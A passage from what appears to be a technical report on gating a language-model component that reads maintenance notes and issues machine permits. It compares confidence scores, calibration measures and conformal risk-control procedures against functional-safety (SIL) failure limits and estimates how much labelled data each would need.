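A probe can learn only from errors in its training data. The message reader makes a dangerous error on 0.2% of messages, so 700 labelled messages would contain one or two dangerous errors, and even the 30,000-message test from earlier sections would contain only about 60. The probe would learn mostly from harmless errors, which may look different inside the model from dangerous ones.

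### Ranking, calibration and selective risk

Researchers usually judge a confidence score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The ten restart decisions in the first section's table include seven correct outputs and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The correct output scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.62.

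AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a gate uses only one. Suppose 95% of wrong outputs score below every correct one, and the other 5% are scattered among the correct ones. The AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which is excellent, but even a strict threshold lets some errors through. If instead every wrong output scores exactly at the median of the correct ones, the AUROC is only 0.5, but a threshold just above the median accepts half of the correct outputs and no errors.

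Two other common measures test calibration. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. If the message reader gave every output a confidence of 0.98, its ECE would be zero because it is right 98% of the time. But the gate would be useless, because it could only accept all outputs or none. Ye and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right half the time and always reports 0.5.

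Engineers often correct overconfident scores with a recalibration curve that maps, say, 0.99 to 0.90. If the curve keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot improve the gate's ranking of outputs. It changes the number at which the engineer sets the threshold, but not which outputs the gate can separate.

ECE is also too coarse for a strict limit. With ten equal bins, the top bin covers every score from 0.9 to 1. An ECE of 0.01 would be very good, but it is nearly 50,000 times the message reader's allowance of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per accepted output. A safety claim needs the selective risk for dangerous errors, measured at the threshold the plant will use.

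### Performance at target risks of 5% to 30%

Few studies test scores the way a gate would use them. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did so in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral. They used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA for general knowledge, BioASQ for biomedical research, and MedicalQA, which they describe as the hardest. For each question, a model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, then ten more at temperature 1 to calculate semantic entropy. Another language model judged whether the first answer was correct.

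They trained a correctness probe on 70% of the questions, set thresholds on 15% and tested on the remaining 15%. They also combined the probe with each of the other scores. The table gives the AUROC range across the four models.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a gate | 52–72% | 36–50% | 17–23% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.50–0.78 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.55–0.69 |
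| Semantic entropy | 0.75–0.88 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Correctness probe | 0.75–0.89 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Semantic entropy and probe combined | 0.79–0.91 | 0.70–0.79 | 0.63–0.79 |

The best score varied by model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did better than the probe for Llama and Ministral, while the probe did better for Qwen. Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy, including both correct answers and wrong ones that Phillips and colleagues call "confidently wrong". The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier, so Phillips and colleagues combined the probe with semantic entropy.

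They then chose target risks from 5% to 30%. For each target, they set the loosest threshold that met it on the calibration questions and measured the actual share of wrong answers on the test questions. With Ministral on BioASQ, no threshold on an entropy-based score alone brought the error rate below 15% unless the gate rejected nearly everything. Adding the probe made lower rates possible.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, but their detailed results are less consistent. Adding the probe to token log-probability raised the AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set, while adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five and lowered it in seven. The effect on the average gap between target and actual risk was also mixed. The gap fell from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points for Gemma on TriviaQA but rose from 19.7 to 38.9 for Qwen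 on BioASQ. The smallest average gap for any method was 2.9 percentage points.

The lowest target, 5%, is within the SIL 1 band for functions with rare demands, where the PFD can be just under 10%. It is five times the upper limit for SIL 2 and 50 times that for SIL 3. Even the SIL 1 comparison is too favourable, because selective risk is the error rate among all accepted outputs, while PFD is the failure rate among demands only. If 5% of messages give a reason to block, the component could miss every one of them and the gate could still have a selective risk of 5%.

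The gap is much larger for the hourly limits. At 48 accepted messages an hour, a 5% error rate with one error in ten dangerous gives 0.24 dangerous errors an hour, or 24,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling. This is worse than using the message reader without a gate, which has an error rate of only 2%. The study's targets were high because the questions are hard for small models. But each test set had only 150 questions, so even if a gate had accepted all of them without an error, the result would have shown only that its error rate was below 2%.

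### Scores for function calls

A permit is more like a function call than an answer to a quiz question. In a function call, the model writes a structured command for other software to execute, such as one that releases machine 4. Ye and colleagues tested confidence scores on function calls from eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. Across four kinds of task, sequence log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.76. Semantic entropy averaged 0.72, even though it needs ten extra runs. The version they tested groups only identical calls.

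They traced the weak result for semantic entropy to the models' high token probabilities. The wording of a function call can vary little, so the average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to general questions. In one example, a model added an unwanted date, "year=1882", to a call about a sculpture. All ten samples made the same mistake and differed only in punctuation, so the entropy did not reveal the error. The sequence log-probability was more sensitive because the model had given a slightly lower probability to the token "year".

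Ye and colleagues then left out tokens that the format requires, such as the equals sign before a value, and scored only those that affect the meaning. AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not statistically significant, but a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091.

They also measured the effect of a gate that rejects the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence. Accuracy on the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest task and from 79% to 86% on the hardest. Per 100 calls, errors executed fell from about 8 to 2.8 on the simplest task and from 21 to 9.8 on the hardest, so the gate stopped about two-thirds of errors on the simplest task and just over half on the hardest. If a gate stopped two-thirds of the message reader's dangerous errors, 0.04 an hour would remain, which is 4,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

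### When the test favours one score

A comparison of confidence scores can also be wrong because the test marks answers badly. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight scores on four models and four question sets, changing only the marking method. Some common marking methods count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. One widely used version gives lower marks to long answers, even correct ones, because the extra words do not match.

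Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer. Under word-overlap marking, a long correct answer therefore tends to get both a low confidence score and a low mark, and the test counts this match as a success for the confidence score. Answer length did about as well as some serious confidence scores under this marking, but ranked last when a language model marked the answers.

Santilli and colleagues prove that this problem is not limited to length. If marking errors are unrelated to the confidence score, they add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the same factor influences both, the errors systematically bias the comparison towards some scores. They recommend using a language model as the judge and checking it against human markers. They also warn against using the same model to judge answers and to produce the confidence score.

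The message reader answers either "permit" or "block", so its answers can be marked without measuring word overlap. But if a similar model labelled the test messages, mistakes that both models make would be marked as correct, and the confidence score would look best on the errors that the gate most needs to stop.

### The floor set by confidently wrong errors

Suppose that 95% of the message reader's dangerous errors have low scores and the gate stops them all. The other 5% have the same range of scores as correct outputs. If the gate accepts all the correct outputs, it also lets through 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 dangerous errors an hour, which is 600 times the SIL 1 ceiling. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed 5%.

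| Dangerous errors that score like correct outputs | Dangerous errors per hour | Multiple of the SIL 1 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.024 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 600 |
| 1% | 0.0012 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 0.00012 | 12 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 0.00001 | 1 |

A stricter threshold lowers the hourly rate of dangerous errors, but it rejects correct outputs in the same proportion. About one in 10,000 accepted outputs is therefore still a dangerous error, and only a different score or a better model can lower this floor on the selective risk. With the current score and model, the gate could meet the hourly ceiling only by accepting one message in 600, or one every ten hours.

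Published results suggest that 5% may be too low. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models make with high certainty even though they know the answer. They chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put an introduction before each one, such as a child asking for help with a school project. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways, including token probability and semantic entropy. For between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones.

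That threshold was a compromise between two kinds of mistake. A strict safety threshold would let through fewer errors, but many errors had very high scores. For one setting of the Mistral model, about 20% of errors had a token probability above 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, the kind a plant would use, about 20% of errors were above 0.9.

These errors were partly systematic. The researchers compared the questions that produced confident errors under two different introductions. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for same-sized random sets of errors. The same confident mistake could therefore recur in a plant whenever a certain kind of message arrived.

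A follow-up, *HACK* by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), found that models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer. Some methods that reduced errors well on average did much worse on these high-certainty errors. A probe trained specifically to detect them beat general methods by 1% to 5%. The message reader would need a much larger improvement, because its share of confident errors would have to fall from 5% to less than 0.01%.

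### Calibration and abstention in newer models

The models in these studies are small, and newer ones often have better-calibrated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been at a certain place at a certain time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, including the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score, 0.367. Larger models within a family did better, and GPT-5 did better at its standard and high reasoning settings than at its low one.

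Better calibration does not always bring better ranking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. AUROC had also generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks, where it was worse for some of the newest models.

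Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found the opposite combination, a useful ranking with very poor calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 problems that remained after checks, it predicted an average success rate of 62% and solved nine, or 10%. The AUROC was 0.71, so the predictions helped to identify promising problems. But the model solved only four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher. Predicting success on unsolved mathematics is much harder than scoring a finished reading of a repair note, but the result shows that a model can have a respectable AUROC and still be wrong often when its confidence is highest.

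A study closer to the running example, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), asked six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the models received only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search a full folder. The table shows what would happen if a gate accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90.

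| Model and condition | Answers at 90 or above | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, needed documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the needed documents, this gate would have accepted all its answers and stopped no errors. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in the same condition, and the gate would have cut its error rate from 10.6% to 5.2%, though five of the 97 accepted answers would still have been wrong.

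Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80. Sánchez later found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers, and a provisional rescoring reduced the figure to about 50%. Rabanser and colleagues had a similar problem with their 50 customer-service tasks, 24 of which earlier researchers had found to contain errors. Leaving these out made the agents look better calibrated, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong and so makes a confident agent look overconfident.

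*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models could predict if they would refuse a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.017, compared with 0.095 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions at the highest confidence level. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 76.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence.

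A model could also help the gate by answering "I don't know". The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports OpenAI's explanation that models often guess instead because most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing earns a higher score. OpenAI proposes deducting marks for wrong answers but not for abstaining. High accuracy does not guarantee that a model abstains when it should. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on a test of factual recall, but only 15th on a measure of how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

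### Whether stronger models lower the floor

The floor is the number of dangerous errors multiplied by the share of them that get confidence scores like those of correct outputs. Stronger models make fewer dangerous errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were incorrect for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, compared with 12.7% for the earlier o3. If the message reader's errors fell in the same proportion and the 5% share stayed the same, the floor would fall from 0.006 to about 0.002 dangerous errors an hour, which is still more than 200 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

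The effect on the second factor, the share of errors that are confident, is less clear. A stronger model may first stop making the errors it was unsure about, which would raise that share. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues found that errors by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had certainty levels similar to, and sometimes slightly higher than, those of a 9-billion-parameter version. If the message reader made a tenth as many dangerous errors but the confident share rose from 5% to 20%, the floor would fall by only 60%, to 0.0024 an hour.

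None of these studies measured how the share of dangerous errors that are confident changes as models improve, and the benchmarks are too small to measure it at the required level. A plant can estimate this share only from its own messages, and the estimate may change whenever the plant replaces the model. If the share stayed at 5% and one error in ten remained dangerous, the gate could accept every correct output and still reach the SIL 1 ceiling only if the model misread at most one message in 30,000, instead of one in 50.

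## Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee and keeping it valid

The gate needs a threshold for the confidence score. Engineers usually set it by running the component on calibration data, which are labelled messages not used to train the model or the score, and counting the errors each threshold would let through. A low count may be partly luck, so statisticians have developed procedures that attach a guarantee to the chosen threshold.

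Some of these procedures limit the selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Others limit the share of all messages whose output is both accepted and wrong. If a gate accepts 10% of outputs and half of those are wrong, the selective risk is 50%, but only 5% of all messages are accepted and wrong. Either quantity can be converted to an hourly rate. The message reader's SIL 1 allowance is 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous errors per message, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per accepted output at 80% coverage.

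The guarantees also differ in strength. A high-confidence bound holds for, say, 95% of the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. An average bound holds only on average over all those sets, so the gate built from one particular set may well exceed it.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, rank m labelled outputs by confidence and search for a threshold by repeated halving, which takes about log₂ m steps. At each step they count the k errors among the n accepted outputs and solve this equation for b, an upper limit on the selective risk:

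Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ ÷ ⌈log₂ m⌉

The left side is the chance that a gate with a selective risk of b would make at most k errors in n accepted outputs. On the right, δ is the permitted chance of a wrong guarantee, and dividing it by the number of steps corrects for testing several thresholds. If b is below the target, the next step uses a looser threshold; otherwise, it uses a stricter one. With no errors and a single threshold, the equation becomes the failure-free test formula.

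Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a network that misclassified about 6.5% of small photographs. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set a gate with a 1% target error rate on accepted images and δ = 0.001, the maximum allowed probability that the true rate exceeds the target. On new images, the gate accepted 79%, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. The method gives a high-confidence bound on selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs. An engineer can use it to bound the rate of dangerous errors by counting only those errors.

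### Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal methods rely on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration messages and future messages could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. If it holds, the next message's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. With 99 calibration scores, for example, the next score has at most a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all of them.

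Split conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers for each new message. For each of n calibration messages, the engineer calculates a score for how badly the correct answer fits according to the model, for instance one minus its probability. The cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, which is the 95th of 99 for α = 0.05. The set for a new message contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off, and it includes the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

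The message reader could accept an output only if the set contained that answer and no other. A wrong output could then be accepted only if the set had left out the correct answer, so the chance of an output being both accepted and wrong could not exceed α.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of loss. For a gate, the loss on a message is 1 if the threshold accepts a dangerous error and 0 otherwise. The engineer chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

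(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of dangerous errors accepted among all n calibration messages. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next message is an accepted dangerous error.

Even with k = 0, this condition requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. An α of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires 999,999 labelled messages, and meeting the message reader's allowance takes about six million. With fewer messages, the only valid choice is to reject everything. Functions with rare demands need far less data. If the engineer calibrates only on messages that give a reason to block, 99 are enough for a PFD of 10⁻² and 999 for 10⁻³.

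These bounds hold on average over both the random choice of calibration data and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Suppose the engineer calibrates on six million messages and sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring dangerous error. If no scores tie, the chance that this gate's true rate exceeds one in six million is (1 − 1/6,000,000)^6,000,000, or about 37%. An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the gate the plant will install still needs the 18 million messages of the failure-free test.

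The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any message. "Accepted and wrong" meets this condition because rejecting an output can only remove an error. Selective risk does not, since it rose from 17% to 25% in the first section's table when the threshold rose from 0.90 to 0.95. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the engineer chose.

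One remedy is to replace each loss with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average curve, which inflates the estimated risk less but gives an asymptotic guarantee, one that becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) accepts an asymptotic guarantee for language model answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds the average for any loss by adding a margin to α for the chance of picking a bad threshold. Even a small margin could exceed a target near 10⁻⁷. For an hourly limit, the accepted-and-wrong rate is simpler to use and needs none of these corrections.

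### Learn then Test

To obtain a high-confidence bound on selective risk, an engineer can treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start from the assumption that the risk at a threshold is above the target α. They then calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing so few errors if that were true:

p = Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

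Here n is the number of accepted calibration outputs, and k is the number of errors among them. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold meets the target.

Testing several thresholds requires a correction, commonly either the Bonferroni correction or fixed-sequence testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ each time, but the engineer must fix the order in advance and stop at the first threshold that fails. The usual order runs from strict to loose, but it should not start too strictly. If the first threshold accepts only 20 outputs, these are too few to demonstrate a risk below 1%, and the procedure stops there. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

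Learn then Test can also control more than one risk at once, which would suit a plant that has agreed a minimum coverage as well as an error allowance. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found that earlier methods maximised or reported coverage but did not guarantee it together with selective risk, and proposes requiring both together.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach introduced a different approach in 2019, the uncertainty wrapper, which treats the model as a black box and estimates its error rate from the conditions it is working in. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe the steps for a camera that detects pedestrians. A decision tree sorts images into clusters by factors people can understand, such as rain or distance. A separate calibration set then gives each cluster an upper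 limit on its error rate at a chosen confidence level. Another part of the wrapper estimates the chance that an input lies outside the conditions the model was designed for, such as when the car has left the country.

For the message reader, the factors might be the length of a note and the number of unknown abbreviations. A note full of them would then get a high uncertainty even if the model was confident in its misreading. But every output in a cluster gets the same value, so the wrapper cannot pick out a single wrong answer among a thousand similar notes. Clusters also have hard edges. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres gets a very different value from one at 15.1 metres. The several smoother methods they tried made the estimates harder to interpret.

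Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on traffic sign images in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They used at least 200 calibration images per cluster and set the upper limit on each cluster's error rate at 99.9% confidence. After combining successive images of the same sign, the wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. With only 200 calibration images in a cluster, the lowest possible limit would have been 3.4%, even with no errors.

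That confidence level may be too high. The calibration images came from 392 original series, each repeated 28 times with different simulated conditions, and Groß and colleagues report strong dependence between errors within a series. The images therefore provide less information than the same number of independent cases.

Uncertainty wrappers and conformal sets serve different purposes. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues found that the wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single predictions, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide, and that combining the two produced the best answer sets.

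The next table shows how much labelled data each procedure needs to support the message reader's SIL 1 allowance if the gate accepts no dangerous errors. The figures are based on 80% coverage and, for the high-confidence bounds, 95% confidence.

| Procedure | What it limits | Kind of bound | Labelled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective risk | High confidence | 38 million |
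| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set omits the correct answer | Average | 6 million |
| Conformal risk control | Accepted and wrong | Average | 6 million |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | Selective risk | High confidence | 18 million |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Error rate in each cluster | High confidence | 14 million per accepted cluster |

### One threshold, chosen on 10,000 cases

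Suppose the plant has 10,000 labelled messages, on which the model makes 20 dangerous errors. Before looking at the results, the engineer picks five thresholds and a target selective risk of 0.1% for dangerous errors, with 95% confidence. The table shows invented results and the upper limit on the risk at each threshold.

| Threshold | Accepted | Dangerous errors accepted | Limit at 95% | Limit at 99% |
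|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.060% | 0.092% |
| 0.97 | 7,000 | 0 | 0.043% | 0.066% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 1 | 0.059% | 0.083% |
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 3 | 0.086% | 0.112% |
| 0.80 | 9,600 | 9 | 0.164% | 0.196% |

With fixed-sequence testing, the engineer reads down the 95% column and stops at 0.80, the first threshold whose limit is above 0.1%. The loosest valid threshold is therefore 0.90, with 90% coverage. The Bonferroni correction splits the 5% error allowance equally over five thresholds, so each needs 99% confidence. The best choice is then 0.95, with 80% coverage. In both cases the guarantee is for the 0.1% target set in advance, so the engineer cannot afterwards claim the lower figure in the table.

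At a threshold of 0.90 the gate accepts 54 messages an hour, so the guarantee allows up to 0.054 dangerous errors an hour, which is 5,400 times the SIL 1 ceiling. The gate stopped 17 of the 20 dangerous errors in the calibration data, but the guaranteed limit is only a little over half below the ungated rate of 0.12 an hour. With the same 10,000 messages, conformal risk control could at best guarantee an average of about 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per message, and only if the gate accepted none of the dangerous errors among them. Converted to an hourly rate, that is still 600 times the ceiling.

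If an engineer tries many gates and keeps the one with the best result, that gate's 95% limit no longer holds with 95% confidence. Suppose 20 independent gates all have a true risk exactly at the target. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula for N independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. Thresholds on the same score share most of their accepted outputs, so the chance is lower for them, but still above 5%.

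Trying different prompts or confidence scores on the calibration data creates the same problem, and a team may not remember how many it tried. The safest remedy is to choose everything on one part of the data and test only the final gate on the rest. This leaves less data for the test but makes a correction unnecessary.

### Results for language models

Published guarantees for language models have much looser targets than the SIL limits. *LEC* (2025) tested a conformal method for selective risk on eight models and two sets of quiz questions. The method requires that, on average, the share of messages accepted and wrong not exceed α times the share accepted. For one model with a 5% target, the error rate among accepted answers was 4.97%, averaged over 500 random splits of the data. An average so close to the target suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. A high-confidence method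 in the same study was more cautious, and another found no usable threshold for one of the models. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for the threshold's dependence on the calibration data, but its guarantee also holds only on average.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how often a high-confidence guarantee is possible, using six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six confidence scores. With target error rates from 5% to 20% and 90% confidence, the best method certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Most failures to certify occurred because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. Average error rates ran from 3% for extracting structured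 records to 80% for one set of questions. Combining several scores ranked outputs slightly better but did not certify any more combinations.

If the model's error rate μ is above the target α, Kotte shows that any gate must reject at least this share of outputs:

(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

A model with a 24% error rate must reject at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target. The message reader makes dangerous errors on only 0.2% of messages, so a perfect confidence score could stop them all by rejecting just those messages, and a rejection rate that low is no obstacle. The obstacles are high-confidence errors, which no threshold separates from correct outputs, and the amount of data needed to show that the gate has stopped them.

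The next table compares the targets with the PFD bands. It includes two image tasks because they have the strictest results.

| Source | Target or limit | Result | PFD band with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groß and colleagues, traffic signs | 0.72% | 65.9% of cases | SIL 2 |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, photographs | 1% | 79% accepted | Lower edge of SIL 1 |
| *LEC*, quiz questions | 5% | 4.97% wrong on average | SIL 1 |
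| Kotte, text tasks | 5% to 20% | 80 of 716 certified | SIL 1 or none |

Selective risk and PFD are different quantities, so the last column compares only their sizes. The strictest language model target, 5%, is 240,000 times the message reader's allowance per accepted output.

Some of the formulas that work for a risk of 5% would also be impractical for 10⁻⁶. Kotte compared three ways of calculating the upper limit on the error rate. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) to the observed error rate. Bernstein's inequality also accounts for how much the errors vary. The third is a betting method, in which an imaginary gambler's stake grows a little with each correct output and shrinks with each error, and the threshold passes if the stake grows tenfold. The table shows how many accepted outputs each method would need, if all were correct, to certify a risk of 10⁻⁶ at 90% confidence.

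| Formula | Accepted outputs needed |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial, as in Learn then Test | 2.3 million |
| Betting | At least 4.6 million |
| Bernstein | 7.0 million |
| Hoeffding | 1.5 trillion |

Hoeffding's margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a target ten times stricter needs a hundred times more data. A team that uses standard software for conformal methods should therefore check which formula the software uses.

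### Guarantees for a mixture of messages

All these procedures except the wrapper give a single guarantee for the whole stream of messages, and that guarantee no longer holds if the proportions of each kind of message change. In this example, emergency notes make up 1% of the calibration data but 10% of the messages in use.

| Kind of message | Share in calibration | Share in use | Dangerous errors accepted |
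|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Emergency | 1% | 10% | 1 in 100 |

During calibration, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.02% of messages. In use, it is 0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 0.11%. This is about 5.5 times as high, even though the model, the gate and the handling of each kind of message are unchanged.

The calibration data might not reveal this problem. Ten thousand messages contain about 100 emergency notes, and the chance that none of these produces an accepted dangerous error is 37%. Even 100 notes without such an error support an upper limit of only about 3% on the error rate for emergency notes. The plant could set a separate threshold for each kind of message. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) develops this approach for groups of queries. But each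 group then needs enough data of its own, and 100 notes cannot support an average guarantee below about 1%.

If the engineer knows the new proportions, reweighting can correct the estimate. Each emergency note in the calibration data counts 10 times, because such notes are now 10 times as common, and each ordinary message counts 0.91 times. The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on the 100 emergency notes. The 10,000 weighted messages carry as much information as 5,500 unweighted ones, by the usual formula for weighted samples, (Σw)² ÷ Σw².

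Reweighting corrects for a change in how often each kind of message arrives, but not for a change in what the messages mean, such as when a site starts using "OK" for "checked, see fault list". Kotte also points out that when the model is too inaccurate on the new data, reweighting cannot lower the minimum share of rejected outputs.

### When the inputs or the component change

Moving a gate to a new site can invalidate its guarantee. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset, such as news articles, and used them on another, such as social media posts. Of 16 such transfers, 14 exceeded the 10% target.

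Kotte also tried a threshold that adapts during use. For a gate that accepts high scores, the update after each message should be

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (e − α)

where e is 1 if the gate accepted a wrong output and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. An error raises the threshold, and each message without one lowers it slightly. Kotte's published formula has the opposite sign, which would loosen this kind of gate after every error, so the results need some caution. They show violations falling from 15 of 25 cases to one under gradual change, but no improvement on the 14 of 16 in the transfers between datasets.

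Adapting the threshold would be useless at a strict limit. A message reader that met its allowance would make one dangerous error about every 11 years, and the threshold could rise only after such an error. The plant would also have to discover the error, but nobody routinely checks the permits that the gate accepts.

Kotte found a monitor that kept all 16 transfers within the target. It releases an output only while the accumulated evidence indicates that the target is being met, and otherwise abstains. The monitor needs the correct answer for every input, including those it rejects. Kotte proves that if a system learns the correct answers only for accepted outputs, no procedure that accepts any outputs can guarantee the target under arbitrary change. In the running example, the supervisor supplies the correct answers for rejected messages, so the answers for accepted messages would have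 to come from later inspections of machines that received a permit.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the component changes. A new prompt or model version can alter both the answers and their scores, even for identical messages. If the component looks up maintenance manuals and adds passages from them to the prompt, a revised manual can have the same effect. These changes don't show up in the incoming messages, so the plant has to keep versions fixed and record every change.

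After an update, the team can reuse the labels, because the correct answer for a message does not depend on the model. Rerunning 18 million labelled messages takes days instead of years. But each update needs another test, which adds another chance of a wrong guarantee. With 12 updates a year, each tested at 95% confidence, up to 46% of years would include a wrong guarantee if the tests were independent and every version sat exactly at the limit. Splitting the 5% over the 12 tests keeps the yearly chance of a wrong guarantee to at most 5%, but raises the requirement from 18 million clean messages to 33 million. If the team also studies its failures in the labelled messages and adjusts the prompt to fix them, those messages are no longer fresh test data.

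### Detecting drift

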